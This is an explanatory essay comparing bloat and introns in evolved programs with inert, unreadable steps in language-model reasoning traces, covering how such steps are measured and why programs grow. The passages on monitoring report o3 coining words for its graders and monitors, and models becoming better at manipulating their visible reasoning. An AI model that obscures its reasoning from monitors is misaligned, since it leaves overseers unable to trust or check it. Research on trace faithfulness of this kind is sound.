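# What bloat and introns in genetic programming suggest about unreadable reasoning traces

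## Evolved programs and trained reasoning: the background

Genetic programming is a method of searching for computer programs that perform a task well. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each one on the task, and makes the next population by selecting, recombining and mutating the better ones. Engineers have used it to fit formulas to data and to design circuits and antennas. In the early 1990s researchers noticed that the programs in their runs kept growing after they had stopped improving, and that much of the added code did nothing.

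Language models now write reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, that look similar. Developers train the models to write a trace before the final answer and reward them when the answer is right. Some of the text has no effect on the answer, and some of it is hard for a person to follow. This matters because developers read the traces to watch for misbehaviour. Three decades of work on evolved programs might help to explain such traces, but that depends on how closely the two processes match, and they match only in part.

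### How genetic programming works

Most genetic programming systems store a program as a tree. In the expression 1 + x·x, the addition sits at the root. One of its branches ends in 1, and the other leads to a multiplication whose branches both end in x. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) works through a toy run with a population of four such trees. The aim is to find a program that computes x² + x + 1. The system is given only 21 fitness cases, not the formula. These are test inputs with known correct outputs, at x = −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0. A program's fitness determines how likely it is to breed. Here, fitness is the sum of the errors over all the cases, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

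The four random starting programs compute x + 1 (error 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), the constant 2 (17.98) and x (28.7). Selection then favours the better programs, though a good one can be passed over and a poor one can still have offspring. (A common method is the tournament, in which the system draws a few programs at random and the best of them becomes a parent.) In the example, x + 1 passes unchanged into the next generation. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen subtree with a new random one. Here it replaces the constant 2 with x ÷ x, which equals 1, and the error falls from 17.98 to 11.0.

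Subtree crossover makes a child by putting a part of one parent into a copy of another. The system takes 1 + x·x, picks one of the two x's, and puts x + 1 from the other parent in its place. The child is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1, with an error of zero. The example is contrived to succeed after one generation. Real runs typically use populations of at least 500 and last ten to fifty generations.

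Nothing in this procedure requires tidy code. In the example, the tree behind "x + 1" is (x + 1) − 0, the constant 2 is 2 + 0, and the fourth program multiplies x by (−1) − (−2), which is 1. So even before selection begins, three of the four programs contain code that could be deleted without changing the result.

### Introns and bloat

An intron is code in an evolved program that can be removed without changing what the program does. The simplest example is an added (y − y). The word comes from biology, where it refers to noneffective fragments of DNA (*2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review*, 2019). Code that does affect the program's output is called effective code. In *Simplification of genetic programs*, Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022) distinguish code that never runs from code that runs but contributes nothing to the result. The expression (y − y) is the second kind, because the computer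 performs the subtraction every time.

Some researchers define introns more strictly. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, reserves the word for subtrees that could not affect the output even if crossover changed them. By that standard, (y − y) is not an intron, since a crossover that turned one y into an x would change the result. In (y − y) × S, however, the subtree S is an intron, because the product is zero whatever S becomes. The strict definition matters when asking whether useless code shields useful code from damage, but the broad one is enough for questions of readability.

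Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Poli and colleagues warn against treating all growth as bloat, because runs start from small random programs and a correct solution may need more code. Langdon observed clear bloat in programs he evolved for the 6-multiplexer, a logic function in which two of the six inputs select which of the other four to output. In one run the trees reached a cap of a million nodes after 5,355 generations, while the effective code averaged 497 instructions. In longer runs some trees passed a hundred million nodes. The effective code typically lay within a few hundred nodes around the root, with the rest of the tree below it.

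Large programs take more computation to run and may do worse on new inputs. They are also hard to interpret, which Javed and colleagues treat as a separate problem because a person can read and check a small evolved program. Researchers have proposed several competing causes of bloat but have not agreed on one.

### How a language model learns to reason

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, given the text so far, and draws one. The model is called a policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over the texts it may write. Pretraining on a very large body of mostly human text produces the initial policy, and reinforcement learning then changes it.

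DeepSeek-AI set out one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each training question, each a reasoning trace followed by an answer. A program checked whether the mathematical answer was correct or whether the code passed its tests. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an outcome reward. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers, but nothing scored the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI left the content free because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

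The training method was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares the responses to the same question with one another. Each response receives an advantage: how much better or worse it scored than the average of its group, scaled by how widely the group's scores vary. The update makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely, and the next batch comes from the changed policy. If all 16 responses succeed, or all fail, the question gives no direction. A single advantage covers the whole response, so a sentence that settled the answer and a sentence that did nothing get credit together. (How the update weighs long responses against short ones depends on the exact formula.)

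GRPO also penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference model. DeepSeek-AI replaced that reference with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the policy could still move far from the human text it started from. The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. Under the definition above, growth that comes with such a gain in accuracy is not in itself bloat. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

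### What corresponds to what

An inert step is a step in a reasoning trace that can be removed or altered without changing the answer. It is the natural counterpart of an intron in genetic programming. Other parallels between evolved programs and reasoning traces are less exact.

| Genetic programming | Training on reasoning traces | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | Sampled trace with its answer | Partly: a program must handle every fitness case, a trace answers one question |
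| Fitness cases | Questions with checkable answers | Well |
| Fitness | Outcome reward | Well |
| Selection among programs | Advantage within a group of responses | Well: both depend on comparison with rivals |
| Mutation | Chance in the sampling of tokens | Loosely |
| Crossover | No counterpart | – |
| Programs that pass to the next generation | The updated policy | Poorly |
| Random starting programs | A policy pretrained on human text | Poorly |
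| Fixed interpreter that runs the program | The model, which reads its own trace as it writes | Poorly |
| Intron | Inert step | Well, in the broad sense of intron |
| Bloat | Longer traces with no gain in accuracy | Well as a definition; the causes may differ |
| Parsimony pressure (any rule that favours smaller programs) | Length penalty (less reward for longer responses) | Well |

Genetic programming and the training of reasoning models differ most in what they pass on. A successful evolved program can survive unchanged, including its introns, and its descendants inherit pieces of it. In training, the model writes a trace, the checker scores it, and only the resulting change in the policy carries over. An inert step therefore lasts only if the policy remains likely to write it again.

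Some forms of genetic programming come closer to a policy update. Poli and colleagues describe one called probabilistic incremental program evolution (PIPE), which Salustowicz and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. From one generation to the next, PIPE keeps a tree of probability tables instead of a population of programs. It samples new programs from the tree and adjusts the tables so that above-average programs become more likely. However, PIPE chooses each element of a program almost independently, whereas a language model conditions every token on all the earlier ones.

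*Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* describes a method that also evolves a distribution over programs, in this case a grammar with probabilities attached. Earlier work had suggested that introns must grow wherever fitness drives selection, but the new method showed no intron growth on the one problem tested. It found the target law in 5 of 20 runs, while ordinary genetic programming never found it. One problem is thin evidence, but the result means that nobody can assume the causes of bloat still apply when a distribution replaces a population.

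Genetic programming also usually starts from random programs, while a pretrained policy starts out writing readable prose, so an unreadable trace is usually a departure that needs explaining. A rough parallel in genetic programming is seeding, where the first population includes a program that a person wrote or an earlier run produced. A good seed's descendants can take over the population within a few generations. But Poli and colleagues cite a 2002 report in which programs written by people seemed too fragile to do well once evolution began to alter them.

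An evolved program's interpreter stays the same, so the symbol + means addition in every generation. A word in a reasoning trace has its effect through the model that reads it, and training changes that model, so the same word can have a different effect later in training.

### Four kinds of unreadable content

People call traces unreadable for at least four reasons, which may have separate causes.

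Inert steps can be written in clear English. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, on openly available reasoning models. Between 30% and 60% of the models' reasoning steps had minimal causal effect on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Readers have difficulty telling which steps matter, and this is the kind of unreadability that most resembles introns.

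Repetition is easier to see. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a blog essay on the language of traces, one participant quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. Another passage quoted there describes a trace in which the same fourteen-word phrase appears fourteen times before the text moves on. A participant who writes as one of the researchers behind the o3 analyses attributes such loops almost entirely to safety training done after the main reinforcement learning. If so, the loops in o3 are weak evidence about what outcome rewards produce.

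Human-like shorthand drops verbs, articles and spaces. The essay's examples come from DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty and whose traces become terser as they go on. The token counts are poor evidence that this shorthand is compression or the beginnings of a private language. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, and a passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took 89 with the words written out. Some stray Chinese phrases in traces contain an error typical of people typing on a phonetic keyboard. The essay explains the shorthand as an imitation of the way people write hurried notes, which would make pretraining the source of the style.

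Words used in altered senses are harder to catch than visibly degenerate text, because the sentence may look ordinary. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked several terms through part of o3's reinforcement learning. The model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever might be grading or monitoring it from outside the task. Finding these terms took extensive manual review, whereas words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" stood out in visibly degenerate passages. People disagree about how general such drift is. One participant in the discussion under the essay reports nothing comparably strange from any developer other than OpenAI, while another suspects that other developers' traces look cleaner because those developers trained them to be readable.

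Genetic programming is most directly relevant to inert steps in reasoning traces, and perhaps to some repetition. It is of little help in understanding words used in altered senses, because a fixed interpreter keeps the meanings of a program's instructions from changing.

### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a reader, human or machine, can follow a trace. Faithfulness is the extent to which the trace states what determined the answer. A trace can have either property without the other. Quanta Magazine reports a result from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still reached the correct solution. In those cases, the written argument did not produce the solution. Researchers interviewed for the article accepted that findings from smaller open models may not hold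 for the newest commercial ones. This is hard for outsiders to check because the leading American developers do not publish their models' raw traces.

An evolved program's tree is the computation, so it contains everything that determines the output, however many introns it has. A neural network, by contrast, writes a reasoning trace while doing much of its computation internally. Removing every inert step from the trace would make it shorter and probably more legible, but it could still omit the real reason for the answer.

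Both properties matter for monitoring. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company tries not to supervise the reasoning process because training that never scores a trace gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He also reports that the company's ability to rely on reading traces is "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do much more without writing any. Neither of these changes has an obvious parallel in bloat.

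### When the comparison is informative

Few published works compare genetic programming with reasoning traces directly, so most of the matches in the table are inferred from separate evidence on each side. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because human drafts also contain a lot of useless material. The comparison becomes informative when an explanation of bloat leads to a falsifiable prediction about traces. Explanations that depend on crossover don't lead to one. Another explanation depends only on selection, which keeps useless material alongside useful material when it does not reduce fitness. If that explanation applies to traces, inert steps should become more common as training proceeds and rarer when length is penalized.

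Testing this requires counting inert steps both before and after training. The policy first learned from human prose, which contains plenty of redundancy, so a count taken only after training cannot show how many inert steps the training added.

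## How inert content is found in programs and in traces

Researchers can identify inert steps in an evolved program by following the flow of values through it without running it, or by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. Following the flow gives definite answers in a program but only rough ones in a reasoning trace, so most of the evidence about traces comes from changing them.

### Structural and semantic introns

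Linear genetic programming evolves a list of instructions instead of a tree. Each instruction reads one or two registers (numbered memory cells), computes a value and writes it to a register. The program's output is the final value of a chosen register, here r0.

A structural intron has no route to the output. Typically it writes to a register that no useful instruction reads afterwards. An instruction that the program can never reach, because it sits behind an unconditional jump, is inert for a similar reason. Finding such code takes no arithmetic. A semantic intron has a route to the output, but the value it computes makes no difference, as when an instruction adds zero or multiplies by one. A branch that runs only if r1 > r1 also counts as semantic, because one has to know what ">" means to see that the program never takes it.

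Structural introns are easy to produce by accident. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) calculates how likely they are in a program with four registers, one of which is the output. At the last position, three quarters of all possible instructions would be introns, because they write to one of the other three registers. At an earlier position where two registers matter, half would be introns.

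Tree programs have no structural introns, since every node connects to the root, but their semantic introns can be hard to find. In Langdon's logic programs, if one input to an AND is 0 on every fitness case, the subtree that feeds the other input is an intron, as is anything multiplied by zero in arithmetic. The system does not supply the constant 0, but evolution can build it by combining an input with its inverse.

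### Marking the effective instructions

In a program without loops, a single pass from the last instruction to the first finds every structural intron. The pass keeps a list of needed registers, meaning those whose contents at that point can still reach the output. At the end of the program, only r0 is needed. The pass leaves an instruction unmarked if it doesn't write to a needed register. Otherwise, it marks the instruction as effective and removes the register it writes from the list, because the instruction overwrites the earlier contents. It then adds the registers that the instruction reads.

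Take a program with input x and six instructions: r1 = x + 2; r2 = x × 3; r4 = x − 1; r1 = r1 × x; r3 = r2 − r2; r0 = r1 + r3. The pass starts with the last one. (It does not track x, which no instruction overwrites.)

| Instruction, last to first | Needed after it | Marked as effective? | Needed before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 = r1 + r3 | r0 | Yes | r1, r3 |
| r3 = r2 − r2 | r1, r3 | Yes | r1, r2 |
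| r1 = r1 × x | r1, r2 | Yes | r1, r2 |
| r4 = x − 1 | r1, r2 | No | r1, r2 |
| r2 = x × 3 | r1, r2 | Yes | r1 |
| r1 = x + 2 | r1 | Yes | none |

The pass removes only the instruction that writes r4. But r3 is always zero, so the program computes (x + 2) × x, and the instructions for r2 and r3 don't affect the result. The pass keeps them because it tracks only which registers an instruction reads, not what the instruction does with them.

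The pass takes about as long as running the program on one fitness case, so a linear system can strip out structural introns every time it scores a program. The stored copy keeps them, and offspring still inherit them.

### Deleting code to see what changes

To find semantic introns, a researcher can delete one instruction, rerun the program on all the fitness cases, and restore the instruction only if the fitness has changed. In the example, deleting r2 = x × 3 has no effect, because r2 − r2 is zero whatever r2 holds. The result of the test depends on what value replaces the one the deleted instruction would have computed. Deleting r3 = r2 − r2 has no effect if registers start at zero, but if r3 starts at 5, the output rises by 5 and the instruction looks useful.

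Whether an instruction is inert also depends on how it is changed. Corrupting r3 = r2 − r2 into r3 = r2 − x makes r3 equal to 2x, which makes the output wrong. So an instruction that is safe to delete can still be harmful to corrupt. Some tests on traces delete text and others corrupt it, so their results are not interchangeable.

Testing instructions by deleting them one at a time can mistake inert code for useful code, and the reverse. The pair r0 = r0 + 1 and r0 = r0 − 1 does nothing, but deleting either one alone changes the output, so both look useful. If a program contains r1 = x + 2 twice in a row, deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so both look inert, although the program needs one of them.

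The test also covers only the inputs the researcher tries. If the fitness cases run from −1 to 1, code that handles larger numbers looks inert. Trying more inputs helps, but no procedure can find all the inert code in every possible program, because that would require deciding whether any two programs behave identically.

Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, recorded what every subtree outputs on every training input instead of deleting pieces one by one. Where two subtrees give the same outputs, their method replaces the larger with the smaller. As a tree, the example program is ((x + 2) × x) + ((x × 3) − (x × 3)), which has 13 nodes. The whole tree gives the same outputs as its left branch, so the method keeps only (x + 2) × x, which has 5. This removes the code that the backward pass missed. The method also shortens code that is merely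 long-winded, such as x + x + x where 3 × x appears elsewhere in the tree.

Banzhaf and Bakurov applied the exact version of this method to programs evolved for 100 generations on five real-world regression problems, with no limit on tree depth. It made the average tree two to three times smaller. The reductions of up to twenty times reported in the paper's conclusion come from a looser version that merges subtrees whose outputs are only similar. That version changes what the programs compute, and at its coarser settings the best programs barely improved over the run. Even the exact version guarantees the same behaviour only on the training inputs.

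The inert share was far larger in Langdon's million-node trees, but those trees evolved for thousands of generations on a different kind of problem, so no single percentage describes how much of an evolved program is inert.

### A trace has a structure of sorts

A reader can often tell which steps in a reasoning trace support which, even though a trace has no registers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) represents this support as a graph. Each step receives arrows from a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to justify it. A step is "answer-reaching" if a path leads from it to the answer, and "off-path" otherwise. Sorting steps this way is the nearest counterpart to the backward pass, and an off-path step is the nearest counterpart to a structural intron.

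The counterpart is weaker because an instruction in a program can be affected only by the registers it reads, whereas a language model can draw on every earlier token when it writes the next one, whatever the text presents as the reason. An off-path step may therefore influence the answer, and the model may not use a step that the argument appears to need. Liu and colleagues measure the model's reliance on earlier steps separately, by how much those steps improve the prediction of later ones. In their experiments, the share of this reliance that went to off-path steps had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right.

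The structure of the text suggests which parts should affect the model's output, but finding out which parts actually do requires an intervention.

### Altering a step and forcing an answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* that 30% to 60% of reasoning steps have minimal effect. They treated each sentence as a step and altered it by adding a small random amount, between −3 and 3, to its numbers. If a sentence had no numbers, they deleted it. They then cut the trace off right after that step and added "The final result is" to force the model to answer at once. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the answer it had reached after its full trace.

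They ran this comparison twice for each step, once with the earlier steps (the context) intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. This gives two effects and a score:

- necessity effect = P(answer | context intact, step intact) − P(answer | context intact, step altered)
- sufficiency effect = P(answer | context altered, step intact) − P(answer | context altered, step altered)
- True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

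The absolute values mean that a step which misleads the model counts as used, just like a step which helps it.

An invented example shows why the score also tests a step with the earlier steps altered. Suppose a trace works out a total twice. With the trace intact, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Altering the second calculation lowers this only to 0.94, because the model can still use the first, so a test of necessity alone would make the second calculation look inert. With the earlier steps altered, the probability is 0.70 if the second calculation is intact and 0.10 if it is not. The two effects are 0.01 and 0.60, and the score is their average, 0.305.

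Zhao and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, almost 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were calculations, and they were mixed with useful steps throughout the traces. Influence was concentrated in a few steps. In a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

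Some decorative steps looked like careful work. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one hundred-billionth.

Pruning gives the scores some independent support. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. After they trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned traces, its average trace on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the cut is one third, and 66% is roughly what remained.

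### Where the answer settles

Another approach shortens the trace without altering its steps. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, prefer it because the effect of an altered step depends on how the model interprets the alteration. They ended the trace after each sentence in turn, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. To keep only traces in which the reasoning mattered, they required that the model get the question wrong without it and gain at least 50 percentage points of confidence from it.

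Confidence usually rose in a jump rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The study calls the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". Its position varied more between models than between tasks. On tasks that included competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, Google's gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

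Before the boundary, the model in many traces became confident in one answer and then changed to another. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the model often kept hedging and rechecking, but its forced answer stayed essentially the same.

Scalena and colleagues also corrupted numbers on each side of the boundary, using gpt-oss-20b and the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 20% of the numbers altered, the answer survived in 95% of runs when the corruption came after the boundary and in 61% when it came before. With half altered, the figures were 72% and 27%.

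This comparison exaggerates the contrast. The model could still read the intact earlier part when the later text was corrupt. But when the researchers corrupted the earlier part, they cut off the later text, which might have helped the model recover. Corrupting half the numbers after the boundary still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the end of the trace, like r3 = r2 − r2, was safer to delete than to corrupt.

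To find the boundary while a model is still writing, the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations and stopped the trace when the classifier detected a settled answer. The paper reports that this shortens traces by up to 55%, the highest median reduction for any combination of model and task. That result is for Gemma on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, where the classifier fired too early on 16% of traces and never fired on 25%. How much accuracy is lost depends on how cautious the classifier is. On MATH-500, one setting cut 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full-trace accuracy, while a more cautious one cut 26% and kept 98%. The 26% figure is a better guide to how much text a system could safely skip.

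*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives much larger estimates. It finds the shortest opening part of a trace from which the model could already give the correct answer, and counts every step after that as redundant. Across four models and two sets of mathematics problems, 61% to 93% of the steps were redundant by this measure. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, at least half the traces needed only their first step.

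Two features of the method raise the figure. Zhai and colleagues kept every correct trace, including traces for questions that the model might have answered without reasoning, which Scalena and colleagues excluded. They also counted the first correct forced answer, even if it was a lucky guess that the model would have abandoned a sentence later.

The estimate also depends on which model reads the trace. When GPT-4o-mini, which does not write reasoning traces, answered from the same opening parts, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%. Much of the content Qwen could skip was therefore missing from the opening text, so the model must have computed it internally. A program's text determines whether an instruction is inert because the interpreter is fixed, whereas the inertness of a reasoning step also depends on how much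 the model reading it can work out alone.

### Do late steps matter?

The two studies' findings about the ends of traces appear to conflict. Scalena and colleagues found that text after the boundary has little effect, while Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. The way Zhao and colleagues force an answer may explain the difference. Early in a trace, the model gives its eventual answer a low probability whether or not the latest step is intact, so a step that prepares for later work scores close to zero. The method would then count some useful early steps as decorative.

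Late steps have the opposite problem. They often state the answer, so altering their numbers puts a wrong answer right before the model responds. A model that copies the wrong number will appear to have relied on the step's reasoning.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes experiments to separate these possibilities. One removes the closing "The answer is" sentence from traces on grade-school problems and checks whether the model is still most sensitive to changes near the end. Another keeps every calculation correct but puts a wrong number in the closing sentence. If the model repeats the wrong number, it is relying on that sentence over the calculation, and a corruption test would show where the answer is written more than which steps produced it.

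### Sufficiency and necessity

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency and necessity by what would have happened if the trace had been different. It adapts the definitions from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causation.

The sufficiency of a trace is the probability that supplying it makes the answer right, given that the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. The necessity of a step in a trace that led to the right answer is the probability that the answer would have been wrong if a faulty step had replaced it and the model had written the rest of the trace afresh. A combined measure gives the probability that the original trace succeeds and the altered one fails. If the original always succeeds, this is 1 minus the probability that the altered one succeeds, so a step whose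 replacement still leads to the right answer in seven of ten attempts scores 0.3.

Sufficiency and necessity have different meanings in the True-Thinking Score. Zhao and colleagues test the sufficiency of one step when the others are altered, and their necessity effect involves no rewriting because the model must answer immediately.

Yu and colleagues used the combined measure to prune correct traces step by step. Their procedure replaces each step in order, generates several continuations, and keeps the step only if its score exceeds a threshold. A second model judges whether each continuation is logically coherent, so the score reflects more than the final answer. With Qwen-2.5-72B, one version of the procedure cut the average trace on grade-school problems from 114 tokens to 34, but on AIME problems only from 531 to 512. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much longer AIME traces, which another version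 cut from an average of 3,053 tokens to 1,639. The amount of removable text thus depended on how the model tended to write as well as on the difficulty of the question.

### What removal tests can miss

Each way of treating the later steps leaves a different explanation open when a step appears to be inert.

| Change to the trace | What happens to the later steps | Why a useful step may look inert |
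|---|---|---|
| Alter one step, then force an answer (Zhao and colleagues) | They are absent | Its benefit would have come later |
| Replace one step and continue (Yu and colleagues) | The model writes new ones | The model does the missing work again |
| Delete one step from a finished trace | They stay as they were | They already contain its result |

The last row marks a difference between traces and programs. When a researcher deletes r1 = x + 2 and runs the program again, every later instruction runs without it. But if step 3 of a trace finds that a side is 12 cm long and step 4 is "the area is 12 × 5 = 60", deleting step 3 from the finished trace doesn't affect the result, because step 4 already contains the 12. The model may still have needed step 3 to write step 4. The pruning results of Zhao and colleagues have the same limitation. They show that a model can answer without the deleted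 steps once the other steps exist, but not that it could have produced the other steps without them.

Having the model write the later steps again removes this problem but creates another, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) illustrates with a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model is strong enough, it reaches the right answer from any point in the trace, so no step is necessary, even though some may still raise its chance of success. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) uses a test much like that of Yu and colleagues and acknowledges that a low score can mean the trace recovered from the change. Its pruning raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88, but on only ten questions.

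Redundancy makes single-deletion tests misleading for traces, as it does for programs. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports four kinds of change to single steps, including deletion. In the vast majority of cases, none had a meaningful effect. The paper attributes this to the model recovering the answer from other steps. If a trace states a crucial result twice, each statement looks inert while the other remains, like the repeated instruction r1 = x + 2. Counting the steps that can each be deleted alone therefore overstates how many can be deleted together. Removing steps cumulatively gives a better count, although the order of removal then determines which copy survives.

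A check in a reasoning trace can change the answer only if there is an error to catch, much as a branch in a program matters only for inputs that reach it. A programmer can try more inputs until one reaches the branch, but a trace answers a single question, so the researcher has to plant an error in it. Zhao and colleagues do this by altering the context. In some cases the trace contained a planted error and a correct check, and the model followed the error anyway, which is strong evidence that the check was inert. But small random changes to numbers may not resemble the mistakes that models usually make, such as misreading the question, and a check that fails to catch the planted errors might still catch those mistakes.

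A step that looks inert in one trace may not be comparable to an intron, because training acts on habits across many questions. Suppose one check in twenty catches an error. Testing traces individually would show that the other nineteen checks were inert, but the habit of checking would still raise accuracy, so an outcome reward would favour it. Before treating such checks as useless, a researcher would need to know how the model performs when it never checks.

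Edited traces may also be unfamiliar to the model. A program's interpreter executes a strange instruction like any other, but a model given a sentence it would never have written may ignore it, correct it or become confused, and none of these reactions shows how it uses its own text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) reports that such edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks compared with resampling. In resampling, the model writes many alternative continuations and the researcher selects those with the desired property. Resampling also showed how often deleted content comes back. The study measures a sentence's resilience by the number of attempts needed to keep its content out of the later text, and only then estimates the effect of its absence.

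Deletion also shortens the trace, which may matter in itself because even meaningless filler tokens can help some models. Forcing an answer is an intervention too, since the model might have changed its answer if it had continued. Scalena and colleagues add that text after the boundary may serve purposes their test cannot detect, such as supporting the next turn of a conversation.

These limits affect any attempt to test whether training makes inert steps more common. Applying the same test before and after training would cancel errors that affect both measurements equally. But training also makes the model better at the task, and a better model recovers more easily from a missing step. Its steps could then score as more inert even if the text had not changed. A single fixed model could read both sets of traces instead, as Zhai and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini, though the test would then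 measure how one model uses text that another wrote.

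## Why evolved programs grow

Because inert code and growth so often appear together in evolved programs, early researchers thought the inert code caused the growth. Later experiments showed that programs can keep growing when the most thoroughly inert code cannot spread, and that some systems carry a lot of inert code without bloating. Silva (2008), in *Controlling Bloat*, reviews the competing explanations and notes that several could be true at once.

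### Protection from crossover

Crossover usually makes a child worse than its parents. Late in a run, when improvements are rare, a program does well if its children are no worse than it is. Inert code makes this more likely, because crossover within that code does no harm.

Suppose that crossover replaces the code at one randomly chosen node of a program, and that this always ruins the child if the node is effective and never does otherwise. A program with 10 effective nodes out of 20 then has a 50% chance of producing a ruined child. If the program had the same 10 effective nodes but 100 nodes in all, the chance would be only 10%. The two programs have equal fitness, so selection picks them equally often, but 90% of the larger program's children are intact, compared with 50% of the smaller one's. If children inherit their parent's size, the ratio of larger to smaller programs grows by a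 factor of 1.8 per generation, or about 357 over ten generations.

The advantage shrinks as programs get bigger. Going from 100 nodes to 1,000 cuts the risk of a damaged child from 10% to 1%, but raises the number of intact children by only a tenth.

If this explanation is right, growth should weaken when crossover does less damage. Walter Tackett tested that in 1994 with brood recombination, which makes many children from each pair of parents and keeps only the best. Fewer damaged children reach the population, yet his programs grew just as much. Terence Soule and James Foster got the opposite result with a stricter rule, which kept a child only if it was fitter than its parent and otherwise kept the parent. A child that was merely undamaged no longer had any advantage, and growth fell sharply. Sean Luke objected that the rule fills the population with copies of old programs, so it may only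 have delayed the growth.

### Removal bias

Soule then relaxed the rule to accept children that were as fit as their parents. Damaged children still could not enter the population, so protection from damage should have been little reason for inert code to accumulate. The programs nevertheless grew substantially, though less than under ordinary crossover. Soule concluded that growth had another cause, which he called removal bias.

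A crossover is harmless only if the branch it removes lies entirely within inert code, so that branch can't be larger than the inert region. The branch it inserts can be any size, because nothing in that region affects the output.

Suppose a program has 127 nodes, with two inputs to every function and all seven levels full, and one of its 15-node branches is inert. A crossover that cuts at a random point in the inert branch removes 3.3 nodes on average. A random branch from a donor of the same shape has 6.1 nodes on average, so these harmless crossovers add nearly three nodes on average. Crossovers over the whole tree add nothing on average, but the children that survive are those produced by the harmless ones.

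Soule and Robert Heckendorn later found an asymmetry that this argument depends on: the damage done by a crossover rose with the size of the branch it removed but hardly depended on the size of the branch it inserted. The strict rule's results also fit the argument, since the rule gives harmless changes no reward and almost stopped growth. Luke's objection about copied parents applies here too. Silva replies that average fitness rose faster under the strict rule than under ordinary crossover, so the copying does not seem to have stalled evolution. That answers only part of the objection, because copies of old programs could hold the average size down while fitness improved.

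### Blocking the spread of inert code

Both explanations attribute growth to inert code, so removing that code or stopping its spread should end growth. In *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, Harries and Smith (1998) found that removing introns slowed growth but did not end it.

Luke (2000), in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, studied inviable code, which cannot affect the output however it changes. This is the strict sense of "intron" that Langdon uses. Luke's system marked this code and barred crossover from cutting inside it, so the code could no longer absorb damage. The amount of inviable code fell considerably, as the protection theory predicts, but the trees grew more than before. Luke argued, contrary to the usual explanation, that trees grow for some other reason and that inviable code accumulates because they are large.

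The trees in this experiment still contained useless code of the kind Silva calls unoptimized, such as an added zero. A person could delete such code, but crossover could turn it into something harmful. This unoptimized code accounted for the continued growth. The experiment therefore shows that programs can grow without inviable code, but not that they can grow without any removable code.

The protection theory came mostly from work on linear programs, where the distinction matters less. Even in linear programs, Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf later found that most growth came from crossovers that left fitness unchanged, not from those that lowered it.

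### More long programs than short ones

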